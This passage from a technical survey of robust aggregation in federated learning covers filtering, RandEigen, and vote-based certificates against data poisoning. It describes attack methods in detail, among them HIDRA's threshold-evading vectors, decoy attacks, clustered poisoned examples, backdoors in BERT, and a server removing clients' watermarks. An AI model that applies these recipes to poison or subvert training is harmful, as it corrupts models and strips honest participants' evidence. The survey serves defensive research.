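No rule can achieve a bound of smaller order, because the attackers can always hide or imitate rare honest values, such as the 3s in the first example. For noise with thin tails, such as the normal distribution, the bound improves to about ε · √(log 1/ε).

The condition has practical drawbacks. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) point out that the server must know the honest variance in advance to set the threshold, and may have no clean updates to estimate it from. Their own analysis, which uses a similar stability condition, requires a malicious fraction below 1/12, or at most eight clients in 100.

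Stability also requires a lot of data. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) proved that the √ε · σ bound holds with about (d/ε) · log d data points, which is close to the minimum. In their tests, a tenth of the points were false and d ranged from 100 to 400. The filter's error nearly matched that of averaging only the honest points, while the geometric median's error grew with d. The largest test used 400,000 data points, far more than the number of clients in a typical federated experiment.

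To get these results, Diakonikolas and colleagues had to tune the 2016 filter's threshold until it discarded roughly the expected share of points. A naive implementation removed no false points in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative.

They also tested the filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, after adding false records. It removed most of the false records but also some real ones, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, so they were statistical outliers. In federated learning, their counterparts would be honest clients with unusual data.

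### No-regret aggregation

*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) gives a simpler proof by treating filtering as a series of decisions. In each step the server assigns weights to the clients, finds the direction of greatest variance and treats that variance as its loss. It then lowers each client's weight in proportion to the client's squared distance from the average along that direction. No weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the server can't rely on just a few clients. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the cap is 1/90.

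The server's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight, and a standard theorem shows that this kind of procedure has low regret. Equal weights on the honest clients would have given a low loss in every step, because honest updates have a small variance in every direction. The server's average loss must therefore be low, so in at least one step its weights gave a small variance in every direction. The server returns the weighted average from the best step.

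Hopkins and colleagues prove that when at most a tenth of clients are malicious, the variance in this step is at most 60 times the lowest that suitable weights could achieve. The shift in the average grows only with the square root of this factor. Under the filtering formula, ten attackers among 100 clients could move the average by roughly three times the honest clients' standard deviation.

### More parameters than clients

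The bound for strong aggregators multiplies √ε by the square root of the honest updates' maximum variance. Choudhary and colleagues note that this variance may depend on d, the number of model parameters. It does, even with the simplest kind of noise, when the model has far more parameters than there are clients.

Suppose 100 clients train a model with a million parameters, and honest noise is independent across parameters with standard deviation σ in each. The variance would be σ² in every direction over a very large number of updates, but the server has only 100. Along the direction of one client's noise, that client's update is about 1,000σ from the average and the others are only about σ away. The variance among the 100 updates in this direction is therefore about 1,000² · σ²/100, or 10,000σ². In general, with n clients and d parameters, it is about (d/n) · σ² when n is far below d.

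With ten attackers, the strong aggregator's bound is √ε times the square root of 10,000σ², or about 32σ, compared with 316σ for a weak aggregator. The bound is smaller by a factor of √n, or ten, not the factor of √d, or a thousand, that comparing the formulas alone would suggest. If the model grows and the number of clients stays the same, the strong aggregator's bound also grows with √d.

An error of 32σ can be harmful, even though the average of 100 honest updates already has a random error of about 100σ, because the attackers' error can point the same way in every round.

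*A Little Is Enough* shows how much the threshold matters. If ten attackers shift each of the million parameters by one standard deviation (σ), they raise the variance in the direction of the shift to about 90,000σ². A threshold of 4.5 times the honest variance, or 45,000σ², catches them. Diakonikolas and colleagues use nine times the honest variance in their theorem for noise of bounded variance, which puts the attackers right at the limit. If they pass, they move the average by 100σ, as far as they would move a plain average. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires more than ten million clients.

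### Filtering in federated learning

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, used filtering and no-regret aggregation as the server's rule. They keep Yin and colleagues' set-up, with s fixed examples per client and the same measure of error. They assume that the gradient on a single example has a variance of at most σ² in every direction. For strongly convex losses, no method can then guarantee an error of lower order than

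σ · √( ε/s + d/(n·s) )

As before, the first term comes from the attackers and the second from limited data. For the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the first term is at least εd/s.

The next table applies the proven rates to 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Each client has 10,000 examples, the model has a million parameters, and σ = 1. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and gives the square root of each term.

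| Rule | Error from attackers | Error from limited data | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | 3.2 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| Filtering | 0.003 | 1,000 | 1/2 |
| No-regret | 0.003 | 1,000 | 1/3 |
| Either strong rule, other threshold | 0.003 | 1 | not known |
| Best possible | 0.003 | 1 | 1/2 |

With the best version of the strong rules, the attackers add almost nothing to the error that would exist without them. The figure of 1,000 arises because the proof must cover every setting of the parameters at once, and it may overstate the real error considerably. Zhu and colleagues removed it by choosing the threshold differently, but could not show that this version still tolerates nearly half the clients being malicious. They relied on *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2020), which proved that a large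 share of the honest points is stable except with exponentially small probability.

Unlike the momentum bound in *Learning from History*, this bound does not shrink to zero with more rounds. Zhu and colleagues explain that the momentum theorem assumes fresh, independent gradients in every round, whereas their clients reuse the same s examples. For neural networks, their theorem again guarantees only a small gradient.

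In the main experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. The clients held equal-sized random shares of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The network had about 320,000 parameters, and the server aggregated them 1,000 at a time to save computation. Zhu and colleagues compared the new rules with nine older ones under six attacks. Two of the attacks came from Fang and colleagues, one came from *Fall of Empires*, and the other three planted backdoors.

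Filtering and no-regret aggregation did well under all six attacks, while every older rule failed under at least one. Krum and the trimmed mean each lost accuracy under the attack designed for them, and one of the backdoor attacks defeated both the trimmed mean and the median. In a separate test on MNIST, both new rules still worked when 40 per cent of the clients were malicious. Versions that first averaged the updates in buckets had the best guarantees but performed worse than those without bucketing.

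Choudhary and colleagues later ran some of the older attacks against both rules in the same set-up, and accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent. The rules gave every malicious update zero weight in their 20-round test of the trimmed-mean attack.

The theorems only partly explain this success. With 100 clients and 1,000 parameters at a time, the threshold in Zhu and colleagues' theorem includes a factor of more than 300 to allow for the small number of clients. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the threshold in the experiments was only √20 (about 4.5) times a fixed estimate of the honest variance. A lower threshold catches more attacks, but the proof does not apply to it. All clients also had similar data, the easiest case for a filter that looks for unusual updates.

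Even so, by 2022 the new rules had an error of nearly the best possible order, and the attacks that had defeated the older rules did them little harm, so the problem could reasonably have seemed nearly solved. But nobody had designed any of the six attacks to get past filtering. Lee and colleagues raise a less immediate concern, that attackers might still reach their goal without moving the average much in any one round.

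## The HIDRA attack and the reply, 2023 to 2026

Zhu and colleagues' theorems describe a server that finds the direction of greatest variance across all the parameters of an update at once. In their experiments, the server instead split each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtered each chunk separately. In 2023, Choudhary and colleagues showed that attackers can use this chunking to ruin training, even though the same filters had withstood every earlier attack.

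### Filtering in chunks

The server splits the updates into pieces because the full covariance matrix has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 1.7 million parameters, that makes 2.9 trillion entries, or about 12 terabytes. Standard methods for finding the matrix's eigenvectors take on the order of d³ steps, where d is the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that the computation takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic scaling, one pass of the filter would take about two months for 320,000 parameters and 23 years for 1.7 million.

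The server splits every client's update into chunks of 1,000 parameters. It filters the clients' first chunks together and keeps the resulting average, does the same for each later chunk, and then joins the averages end to end. An update with 320,000 parameters gives 320 chunks, and one with 1.7 million gives 1,700. Each chunk's covariance matrix has only a million entries.

The filter's guarantee then covers each chunk separately. If attackers can move each chunk's average by a distance b, they can move the whole average by √c · b, where c is the number of chunks, because the chunks' squared errors add up.

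### Just under the threshold

Within a chunk, the filter returns the average as soon as the variance in every direction is below a threshold ξ. In the attack, which Choudhary and colleagues named HIDRA, all the malicious clients send the same vector. This vector lies a distance D from the honest average, toward zero, and the attackers choose D so that the variance along this line is just below ξ. The variance in every other direction is no higher, so the filter removes no clients.

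If the largest honest variance in the chunk is σ², the distance is

D = √( (ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²) )

and the chunk's average moves by εD. With the experiments' threshold of about 4.5σ² and 20 malicious clients out of 100, D is about 4.5σ and the average moves by 0.91σ. The theorem for filtering allows an error of this order, so for a single chunk the attack only shows that the theorem is close to tight.

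Over 320 chunks, the total error is √320 · 0.91σ, or about 16σ. Over 1,700 chunks, it is about 37σ. The error grows with √(εd), as it does for the median and the trimmed mean.

The attackers push towards zero because a model learns little from an update close to zero. An attacker with a different goal would push in a different direction. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates can estimate their average from the updates its own clients would have sent.

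### What the attack did to accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues used the same set-up as Zhu and colleagues, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and evenly distributed data. They trained small image classifiers with about 320,000 parameters on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 100 rounds, and one with 1.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 400 rounds. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94 to 7 per cent, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

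| Defence and attacker's knowledge | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, all honest updates | 87 | 70 | 62 |
| No-regret, all honest updates | 87 | 70 | not tested |
| Filtering, own clients' data only | 86 | 65 | 26 |

The CIFAR-10 experiments omitted no-regret aggregation because training a single model would have taken several days. In the tenth round, the measured error matched the formula almost exactly and grew with √d.

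With five malicious clients out of 100, the Fashion-MNIST model lost 74 points, at least as many as with 20. The CIFAR-10 model lost just over 20 points with ten malicious clients. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, losses grew most sharply as the share of malicious clients rose from 10 to 20 per cent.

Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper noted that it tested only one type of network and proposed no countermeasure. They also asked about DnC, a 2021 defence that removes the clients that stand out most along one direction. In reply, Choudhary and colleagues described a separate attack that uses a decoy. One malicious client sends a vector very far away in one direction, and the other malicious clients shift their updates at a right angle to that direction, by a fiftieth of the decoy's distance. DnC checks only the decoy's direction, so it removes the decoy and misses the others. In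 a test on 1,000 parameters in a single training step, the error grew with the decoy's distance, but the test didn't measure the effect on accuracy.

HIDRA is easy to recognise because 20 clients send the same vector. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised defence could detect it. An attacker could presumably respond by adding some noise to the vectors.

### How much the chunks matter

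The 18-fold difference between 0.91σ for one chunk and 16σ for 320 chunks usually overstates how much protection is lost by chunking, because σ is the standard deviation of honest updates within a chunk. A filter for whole updates would need a threshold that allows for the variance of whole updates, which is usually larger.

If the server sets each chunk's threshold in proportion to the honest variance in that chunk, then with 100 clients chunking multiplies the possible error by at most √99, or about ten, however large the model is. A hundred updates vary in at most 99 independent directions, so their total variance is at most 99 times the largest variance in any one direction. The largest variances of the individual chunks add up to no more than that total.

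If the noise is independent across parameters, the factor is only about 1.3. The largest variance in a chunk is then about 17 times that of one parameter, and the largest in a whole update of 320,000 parameters is about 3,300 times. The 320 chunks together allow 320 × 17, or roughly 5,500, which is 1.7 times as much as the whole update allows, and the error grows with the square root of this ratio. An attacker could then do almost as much harm to a filter that never splits the updates. The main problem would be that 100 clients are far too few to show how much honest updates normally vary across 320,000 parameters.

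Real gradients are not independent across parameters, so the true factor is probably higher than 1.3. The experiments also used the same threshold for every chunk, which lets attackers deviate further in chunks where honest clients differ little. The limit of ten does not apply when chunks share a threshold. The HIDRA paper's theorem gets its factor of √d by assuming that a chunk's threshold is at least as large as the variance of whole updates. This assumption is a fair worst case, but it is hard to meet when there are fewer clients than chunks.

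### Whether the bottleneck is fundamental

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computation time needed to filter whole updates "is fundamental to the problem of robust aggregation in general". They use a reduction that turns any fast strong aggregator into a fast way of finding the direction of greatest variance.

Suppose that 80 of 100 clients send pure noise. Ten malicious clients send vectors about as long as the noise in one random direction, and another ten do the same in a second direction, at a right angle to the first. The direction of greatest variance is then approximately the difference between these two directions. With a strong aggregator, the server can find it as follows:

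1. It subtracts the robust average from the plain average, which leaves a vector that points between the two malicious directions.
2. It picks out the 20 updates that point most nearly the same way. These are the malicious ones.
3. It finds two of them that are at right angles, scales both to length 1 and subtracts one from the other.

This takes only about n · d extra steps, so a strong aggregator can't be much faster than the best method of finding the direction of greatest variance in such data. If finding this direction were slow, aggregation would have to be slow too, but with 100 clients finding it isn't slow.

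The direction of greatest variance among n updates is always a weighted sum of the updates, measured from their average, so the server can find n weights, one per client, instead of d numbers. It computes the inner product of every pair of updates and puts the results in an n × n table, which takes about n² · d steps. The table's main eigenvector contains the weights.

For 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, n² · d is 17 billion, while d³ is about 5 × 10¹⁸, nearly 300 million times as large. An ordinary computer should complete 17 billion steps in seconds. The server needs to compute the table only once, because when it removes a client it can delete that client's row and column and recalculate the average. Chunking did not save computation, because full eigenvector calculations for 1,700 chunks of 1,000 parameters take about 1.7 trillion steps, a hundred times as many as the exact calculation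 on whole updates.

Choudhary and colleagues mention n² · d for approximate methods in two footnotes, but they base their comparison of defences and their conclusions on d³. The d³ figure makes sense in the theory of robust statistics, where the number of data points, n, usually exceeds the number of dimensions, d. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gives the running time of the 2017 filter as at least n² · d, which becomes d³/ε² once n is as large as d/ε. In federated learning, however, n is usually far smaller than d.

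Power iteration is faster, even for the inputs in the reduction. The server starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which stretches it most along the direction of greatest variance. The server can do this without writing out the matrix, by taking the inner product of the vector with each update and then summing the updates weighted by those products. Each repetition takes about 2 · n · d steps. In the constructed data, the second-largest variance is 1 − ε times the largest, or 80 per cent of it when ε = 0.2. The error therefore shrinks by about a fifth with each repetition, and 50 repetitions reduce it roughly 70,000-fold. The reduction doesn't rule out an aggregator that runs in time close to n · d.

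### Faster algorithms from 2018 and 2019

Cheng and colleagues had already published the first such aggregator in 2018. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true average and looks for weights on the data points that make the variance around this guess small in every direction. If it finds them, the weighted average is a good estimate. If not, the proof that none exist shows which way to move the guess, and each move reduces its distance from the true average by a constant factor. The search for weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices.

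The running time is close to n · d for a fixed malicious fraction, but *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) reports that it also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶. With a fifth of the clients malicious (ε = 0.2), this factor is about 15,600. The table of inner products needs a factor of only 100 for 100 clients, so it would be faster.

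Dong and colleagues removed the dependence on ε. They started from a weakness of ordinary filtering, which examines one direction per pass. If 20 attackers each pull in a different direction, the filter may need 20 passes to find them all. Their algorithm takes account of every suspicious direction at once. It gives the update xᵢ the score

(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ · U · (xᵢ − μ), where U = exp(αΣ) / trace(exp(αΣ))

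Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the updates the server received. The matrix U gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its variance. When α is zero, all directions count equally, so the score depends only on the update's distance from the average. When α is very large, only the direction of greatest variance counts, as in ordinary filtering. Intermediate values of α worked best in the experiments.

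This algorithm's error is of order √ε + √(d/n), measured in standard deviations of the honest clients' updates. The second term is the ordinary error of estimating an average from n samples, and no method can avoid it. With n = 100 clients and d = 1.7 million parameters, it is about 130, so this guarantee is also weak when there are few clients.

Choudhary and colleagues knew of both algorithms but rejected them. They rejected the first because they knew of no solver that could handle its semidefinite programs in high dimensions. Dong and colleagues support this objection, as they also describe the fast solvers behind a similar algorithm as not yet practical. The objection to the second algorithm is weaker. Choudhary and colleagues write that its analysis requires the number of corrupted directions to be known, but the main theorem of Dong and colleagues has no such condition. A better reason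 for caution is that Dong and colleagues tested only the scoring method, on data with up to 8,192 dimensions, and not the complete averaging algorithm.

### RandEigen

In 2025, Lee and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on HIDRA, proposed a defence called RandEigen. They describe it as the first strong aggregator to run in time close to n · d, and do not cite the algorithms of 2018 and 2019. It is, however, much simpler than those algorithms, and it comes with tests on neural networks. In each round the server does the following:

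1. It multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which shortens it from d numbers to k. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, which roughly preserves the distances between updates.
2. It uses power iteration to find the direction of greatest variance among the shortened updates.
3. It measures each update's distance from the average along this direction. It then removes each client with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance, so the farthest client always goes.
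4. It repeats the second and third steps until the largest variance stops changing, and then averages the original updates of the remaining clients. It also stops after 2εn passes, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n clients are left.

The server now watches how the largest variance changes and no longer needs a threshold, so HIDRA has no fixed limit to aim just below. Each pass should lower the variance considerably while distant malicious updates remain, and the variance should level off once they are gone.

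The length k is 100 times the natural logarithm of d, which is about 1,250 for a model with 262,000 parameters. This is an odd choice for 100 clients, because the table of inner products would have only 100 rows and columns, would be exact, and would take less than a tenth as many steps as the random projection. The projection saves steps only when there are more than k clients.

Lee and colleagues tested RandEigen on image classification with 100 clients. They also used 20 clients to fine-tune BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to classify text as positive or negative. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the server's time per round for MNIST.

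| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, HIDRA | Fashion-MNIST, HIDRA | BERT, no attack | BERT, HIDRA | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandEigen | 94.5 | 93.4 | 76.8 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 2.1 |
| Filtering in chunks | 93.0 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 92.9 | 43.7 | 37.5 |
| No-regret in chunks | 93.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 93.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| Average | 94.5 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 94.5 | 44.8 | under 0.01 |

Under HIDRA, the chunked filters did about as badly as plain averaging, while RandEigen lost little or no accuracy. RandEigen was also about 15 times as fast as the older filter at 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times as fast at 9,000.

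RandEigen did well against all ten attacks in the paper (apparently counting HIDRA's image and language versions separately). A backdoor in BERT worked on every triggered input under plain averaging and on 6.6 per cent under RandEigen. Two attacks that poison the data of a single central training run succeeded 87 and 93 per cent of the time without a defence, and less than 5 per cent with RandEigen. The defence continued to work until about a third of the clients were malicious.

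Of the attacks Lee and colleagues tested, only HIDRA was designed to get past a strong aggregator, and it targeted the fixed threshold that RandEigen removed. They acknowledge that HIDRA "overfits to sharp thresholds". They did not test an attack designed for RandEigen, or the small shifts used in *A Little Is Enough*, so the result resembles the early successes of centred clipping.

### What the RandEigen theorem guarantees

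The main theorem requires a malicious fraction of at most 1/12, whereas the experiments in the table used 1/5. If the honest updates are also stable in the sense defined by Diakonikolas and Kane, the expected error is at most β times the largest honest standard deviation in any direction, where

β = √20 · (2/ε + 2)

At ε = 1/12, β is about 116. It grows as the number of attackers falls, to 188 for five malicious clients out of 100 and 903 for one. It should shrink instead, since the best possible error shrinks with √ε. The growth comes from the proof, which treats an honest update as normal if it lies within a distance proportional to 1/ε of the honest average. Lee and colleagues call the bound near-optimal because it does not depend on d, and for a fixed ε that is correct.

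A factor of 116 is too large to rule out serious damage, since HIDRA ruined the MNIST model with an error of about 16 standard deviations. That figure uses the standard deviation of a single chunk, which is never larger than that of the whole update. For a model of this size, RandEigen's bound is hardly better than those for weak aggregators, whose factor √(εd) is about 148 before constants with 262,000 parameters and ε = 1/12. With five attackers out of 100, the weak aggregators' factor is 114, which is less than RandEigen's 188. For BERT, the comparison favours RandEigen much more, because √(εd) is above 3,000 at ε = 1/12.

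The bound also applies only to the error averaged over the server's random choices. An average error of 116 could mean an error of 1,160 in one round out of ten and none in the others. Attackers get a new chance in every round, so a guarantee that held with high probability would be more useful.

The theorem also does not directly cover the actual algorithm, RandEigen, because it applies to a version that uses exact eigenvectors and no random projection. A second theorem extends the result to RandEigen, but it assumes that the exact version keeps the error small with high probability, while the first theorem limits only the average error. The second proof also requires that the projection change each client's chance of removal by no more than about 11 percentage points. By the paper's formula, this can fail with probability up to 8/d^0.225, where d is the number of parameters. That limit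 is 48 per cent for 262,000 parameters and 12 per cent for BERT.

The experiments also lose the protection of the stopping rule. The server is supposed to stop when (1 − 5ε)n clients remain, which protects the honest ones, but at ε = 0.2 this number is zero. The server can then make up to 40 passes, stopping early only if the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000, which is unlikely while every pass removes at least one of 100 clients. If honest noise is normally distributed, each pass removes about 30% of the remaining clients, so the procedure as printed would soon discard nearly all of them. The good accuracy in the experiments suggests that the actual code stops earlier, in which case the tests and the theorem concern somewhat different algorithms.

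### A later use

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) reports the first test of RandEigen by another group. In this test, a dishonest server uses RandEigen against honest clients. Some of these clients train on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, so that they can later prove that their data went into the model. The server wants to remove this evidence without harming the model.

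Researchers tested RandEigen on language models with up to 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on data from 30 clients. When two clients used watermarked text and the server averaged the updates, the watermark was detectable in the largest model with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. With RandEigen the p-value was 0.28, which is no evidence of a watermark. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34 per cent. In one series of tests, RandEigen removed more than 90 per cent of the watermarked updates, even when nine of the 30 clients used watermarks.

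About half of the clients that it removed had no watermark, as simple geometry would predict. If nine of 30 clients send similar updates far from the rest, the average lies three tenths of the way towards them. Each of the 21 other clients is then 3/7 as far from the average as the nine are, so the server removes it with probability 3/7. In a single pass, the server removes all nine and, on average, nine of the others. In general, a pass that removes a distant group of attackers also removes about as many honest clients. This does little harm when all clients have similar data, but it could do more if the honest clients removed are the only ones with data on a rare disease.

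When all the clients used machine-generated text and the watermark left the text's statistics unchanged, RandEigen could no longer tell watermarked clients from unwatermarked ones. About 93 per cent of the clients it removed had no watermark, and about 60 per cent of the watermarked clients stayed.

Huang and colleagues also filtered the model in chunks. They treated each layer separately, and had to split the largest layers into eight or 16 parts to fit them into their processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. The splitting was probably needed because of the random matrix, which has about 1,700 columns for a layer with 25 million parameters and takes up some 170 gigabytes when stored in full. By contrast, a table of inner products for 30 clients has 900 entries. Attackers can bias each layer separately as long as the server filters layers separately, although there are far fewer layers than chunks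 of 1,000 parameters.

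## Certificates from splitting and voting, 2017 to 2026

The theorems about aggregation rules limit how far attackers can move an update, but they don't guarantee what the model will predict. A separate line of research addresses predictions directly, and began with training on one machine, where the attacker controls some of the training examples instead of some of the clients.

### Bounding the damage after outlier removal

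A common defence against poisoned data is to discard unusual examples and train on the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated the most harm that any attack could do to a model trained this way. They assumed that the attacker knows the filter and can add poisoned examples to a clean dataset, up to a fraction ε of its size.

Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so its total is no higher than that of any other model θ. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is no higher than θ's total either. Dividing by the number of clean examples gives

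clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε · (largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter)

Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 30 per cent poisoned data, the trained model's average clean loss is at most 0.02 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.08. The loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the model gets at most 8 per cent of the clean examples wrong.

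The bound assumes that new data resemble the training data and that the filter discards few important clean examples. It also assumes a convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks, where training can end in a poor local minimum.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class, and it removed examples too far from their centre. With 30 per cent poisoned data, they certified an error of at most 7 per cent for telling handwritten ones from sevens, and 10 per cent for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4 per cent. IMDB film reviews were much harder to protect, and adding only 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Each review has nearly 90,000 word counts, most of them irrelevant, so an attacker can change a lot while staying near the centre.

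The certified error of 7 per cent holds only for a filter that knows the true centres, which nobody does in practice. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, attackers shifted the estimates, and the error on ones and sevens rose to 40 per cent. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify this realistic filter on both sets of images when at most 5 per cent of the data was poisoned.

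In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) then attacked five realistic filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of every class. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error on IMDB from 12 to 29 per cent. Adding about 124 poisoned emails to a collection of 4,137 raised a spam detector's error from 3 to 24 per cent.

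One of the filters removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The attackers placed their examples close together so that they were one another's neighbours, a method that had also worked against Krum. Similar clustering defeated a filter that detects examples the model fits badly, because the model adapts to a large enough cluster. Both filters failed because the poison could change what counted as normal. Filters that measure distance from a class centre were harder to influence with so few examples, so the attackers searched for the most damaging positions those filters would still accept. On text, the filters accepted a wide range of positions.

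### A certificate that only counts votes

Voting, which Cao and colleagues used with random subsets of clients, needs no description of normal data. In the simplest version, the server splits the clients into separate groups and trains one model with each. Each client belongs to one group, so m malicious clients can corrupt at most m models. The worst a corrupted model can do is switch its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction cannot change as long as

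m < (a − b)/2

Suppose that 1,000 clients are split into 100 groups of ten, and each group trains one model. For one picture, 80 models vote "cat", 15 vote "dog" and five vote for other labels. If 32 malicious clients each turn one vote from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by 48 to 47. A 33rd could make "dog" win by 48 to 47. The prediction is therefore safe against any 32 clients, or 3.2 per cent of the total, whatever they send and however much they know.

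This count assumes the worst case, in which every attacker is in a different group. If 32 attackers were assigned to groups at random, they would be in about 28 different groups on average.

In a real system, the server receives the votes only after any attack has happened, but the same argument works in reverse. If the vote is 80 to 15 and at most 32 clients are malicious, the answer would have been the same without them. Attackers can still reduce the margin. If 20 of them turn 80 to 15 into 60 to 35, the answer is still right, but the server can now certify it against only 12 malicious clients.

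In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) applied the method to training examples. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group, so adding or deleting one example affects only that group's model. They certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST (about 0.8 per cent of the training data), but only nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02 per cent).

The number of groups largely explains the gap. Even a unanimous vote can withstand attackers in at most half the groups, so a certificate against 500 poisoned images needs about 1,000 groups. Each group then gets around 60 MNIST images, from which a model can learn a fair amount about handwritten digits. It would learn much less about photographs from the same number of examples.

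The vote also protects against backdoors, because the server can certify the prediction for a picture containing the attacker's mark. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the mark must not already fool models trained on clean data.

### Voting with clients

*FLCert* splits clients instead of examples, grouping them by user IDs that clients cannot change after registration. In the main MNIST test, 1,000 clients formed 500 groups of two. With 100 malicious clients, the certified accuracy was 81 per cent when all clients had similar data and 74 per cent when they didn't.

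The proof puts no limit on how much honest clients may differ, which is a big advantage over the guarantees for aggregation rules. Unequal data can still make the individual models worse. If only two hospitals in 100 treat a rare disease, at most two of the models learn about it and the others outvote them, so the server may certify a wrong diagnosis.

Larger groups lower the maximum share of malicious clients that any prediction can withstand, from 25 per cent with groups of two to 5 per cent with groups of ten. The next table shows this limit for the set-ups in *FLCert*, which also include smartphone sensor data and Reddit posts.

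| Dataset | Clients | Groups | Most malicious clients any certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 250 (25%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 10 (10%) |
| Phone sensors | 30 | 15 | 7 (23%) |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 250 (0.3%) |

On Reddit, the server could raise the limit by making more groups, but it would then have to train and store thousands of models.

### The price in accuracy and computation

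Without an attack, a single model trained with all clients was more accurate than the vote on every dataset that *FLCert* tested. Using more groups made the vote safer but less accurate, because each model learned from fewer clients.

Accuracy can fall severely when labelled data are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested the method on a network of citations between scientific papers, in which models predict each paper's subject. One model trained on all the labels was right 79 per cent of the time, but a vote among 80 models was right only about 40 per cent of the time. With 281 groups, each model would have had an average of four labelled papers from which to learn seven subjects. To reduce the loss, they have each model predict the missing labels and then train on its most confident predictions.

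Training many models doesn't have to mean more work for each client than training one. In the MNIST test, a single shared model needed about 1,000 rounds to converge, while a group's model needed fewer than 100. When each client did as much work as it would for one shared model, the certified accuracy with 100 attackers was 73 per cent, almost the same as the 74 per cent achieved with longer training. The server does have extra work, because it has to store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

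*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several models, in a pattern that limits how many votes the example can influence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least s clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/s poisoned ones. Voting can get close to this limit by training N/s models on s examples each. If the conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as few examples as possible, no defence can do better than voting by more than a constant factor.

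### False certificates and small ones

An attacker breaks a voting certificate by changing a certified prediction while controlling no more clients than the certificate allows. The proof relies only on counting votes, so this can happen only if the real system differs from the one in the proof. For example, the proof requires that a group of honest clients always produces the same model, so *FLCert* fixes the random numbers used in training.

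A certificate can also fail against an attacker it wasn't designed for. Levine and Feizi count poisoned examples, but a malicious client in federated learning can poison all of its examples. A certificate against nine poisoned examples therefore doesn't protect against even one client with ten. Similarly, *FLCert* points out that one client can defeat CRFL, which obtains certificates by adding noise, because CRFL assumes a limit on how much clients change their training data.

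One version of *FLCert* allows a small risk of false certificates. It draws random groups of clients that may overlap. Because 100 clients can form about 17 trillion different groups of ten, the server trains models for only a sample of the groups and estimates how the rest would vote. In the experiments, the probability of at least one false certificate in a whole test set was at most 0.1 per cent.

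A valid certificate can still be too small to be useful. The CIFAR-10 certificate against nine added images gives no guarantee against an attacker who can add 100. Similarly, whether protection against 3.2 per cent of clients is enough depends on how many an attacker can realistically control.

*FLCert* proves that its certificates are the largest possible without assumptions about how the models learn. With one more attacker than a certificate covers, some training method would make the prediction change or end in a tie.

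### Following every possible training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model and calculates a range for each parameter that contains every value an attack of a given size could produce. If a prediction is the same for all parameters within these ranges, no such attack can change it.

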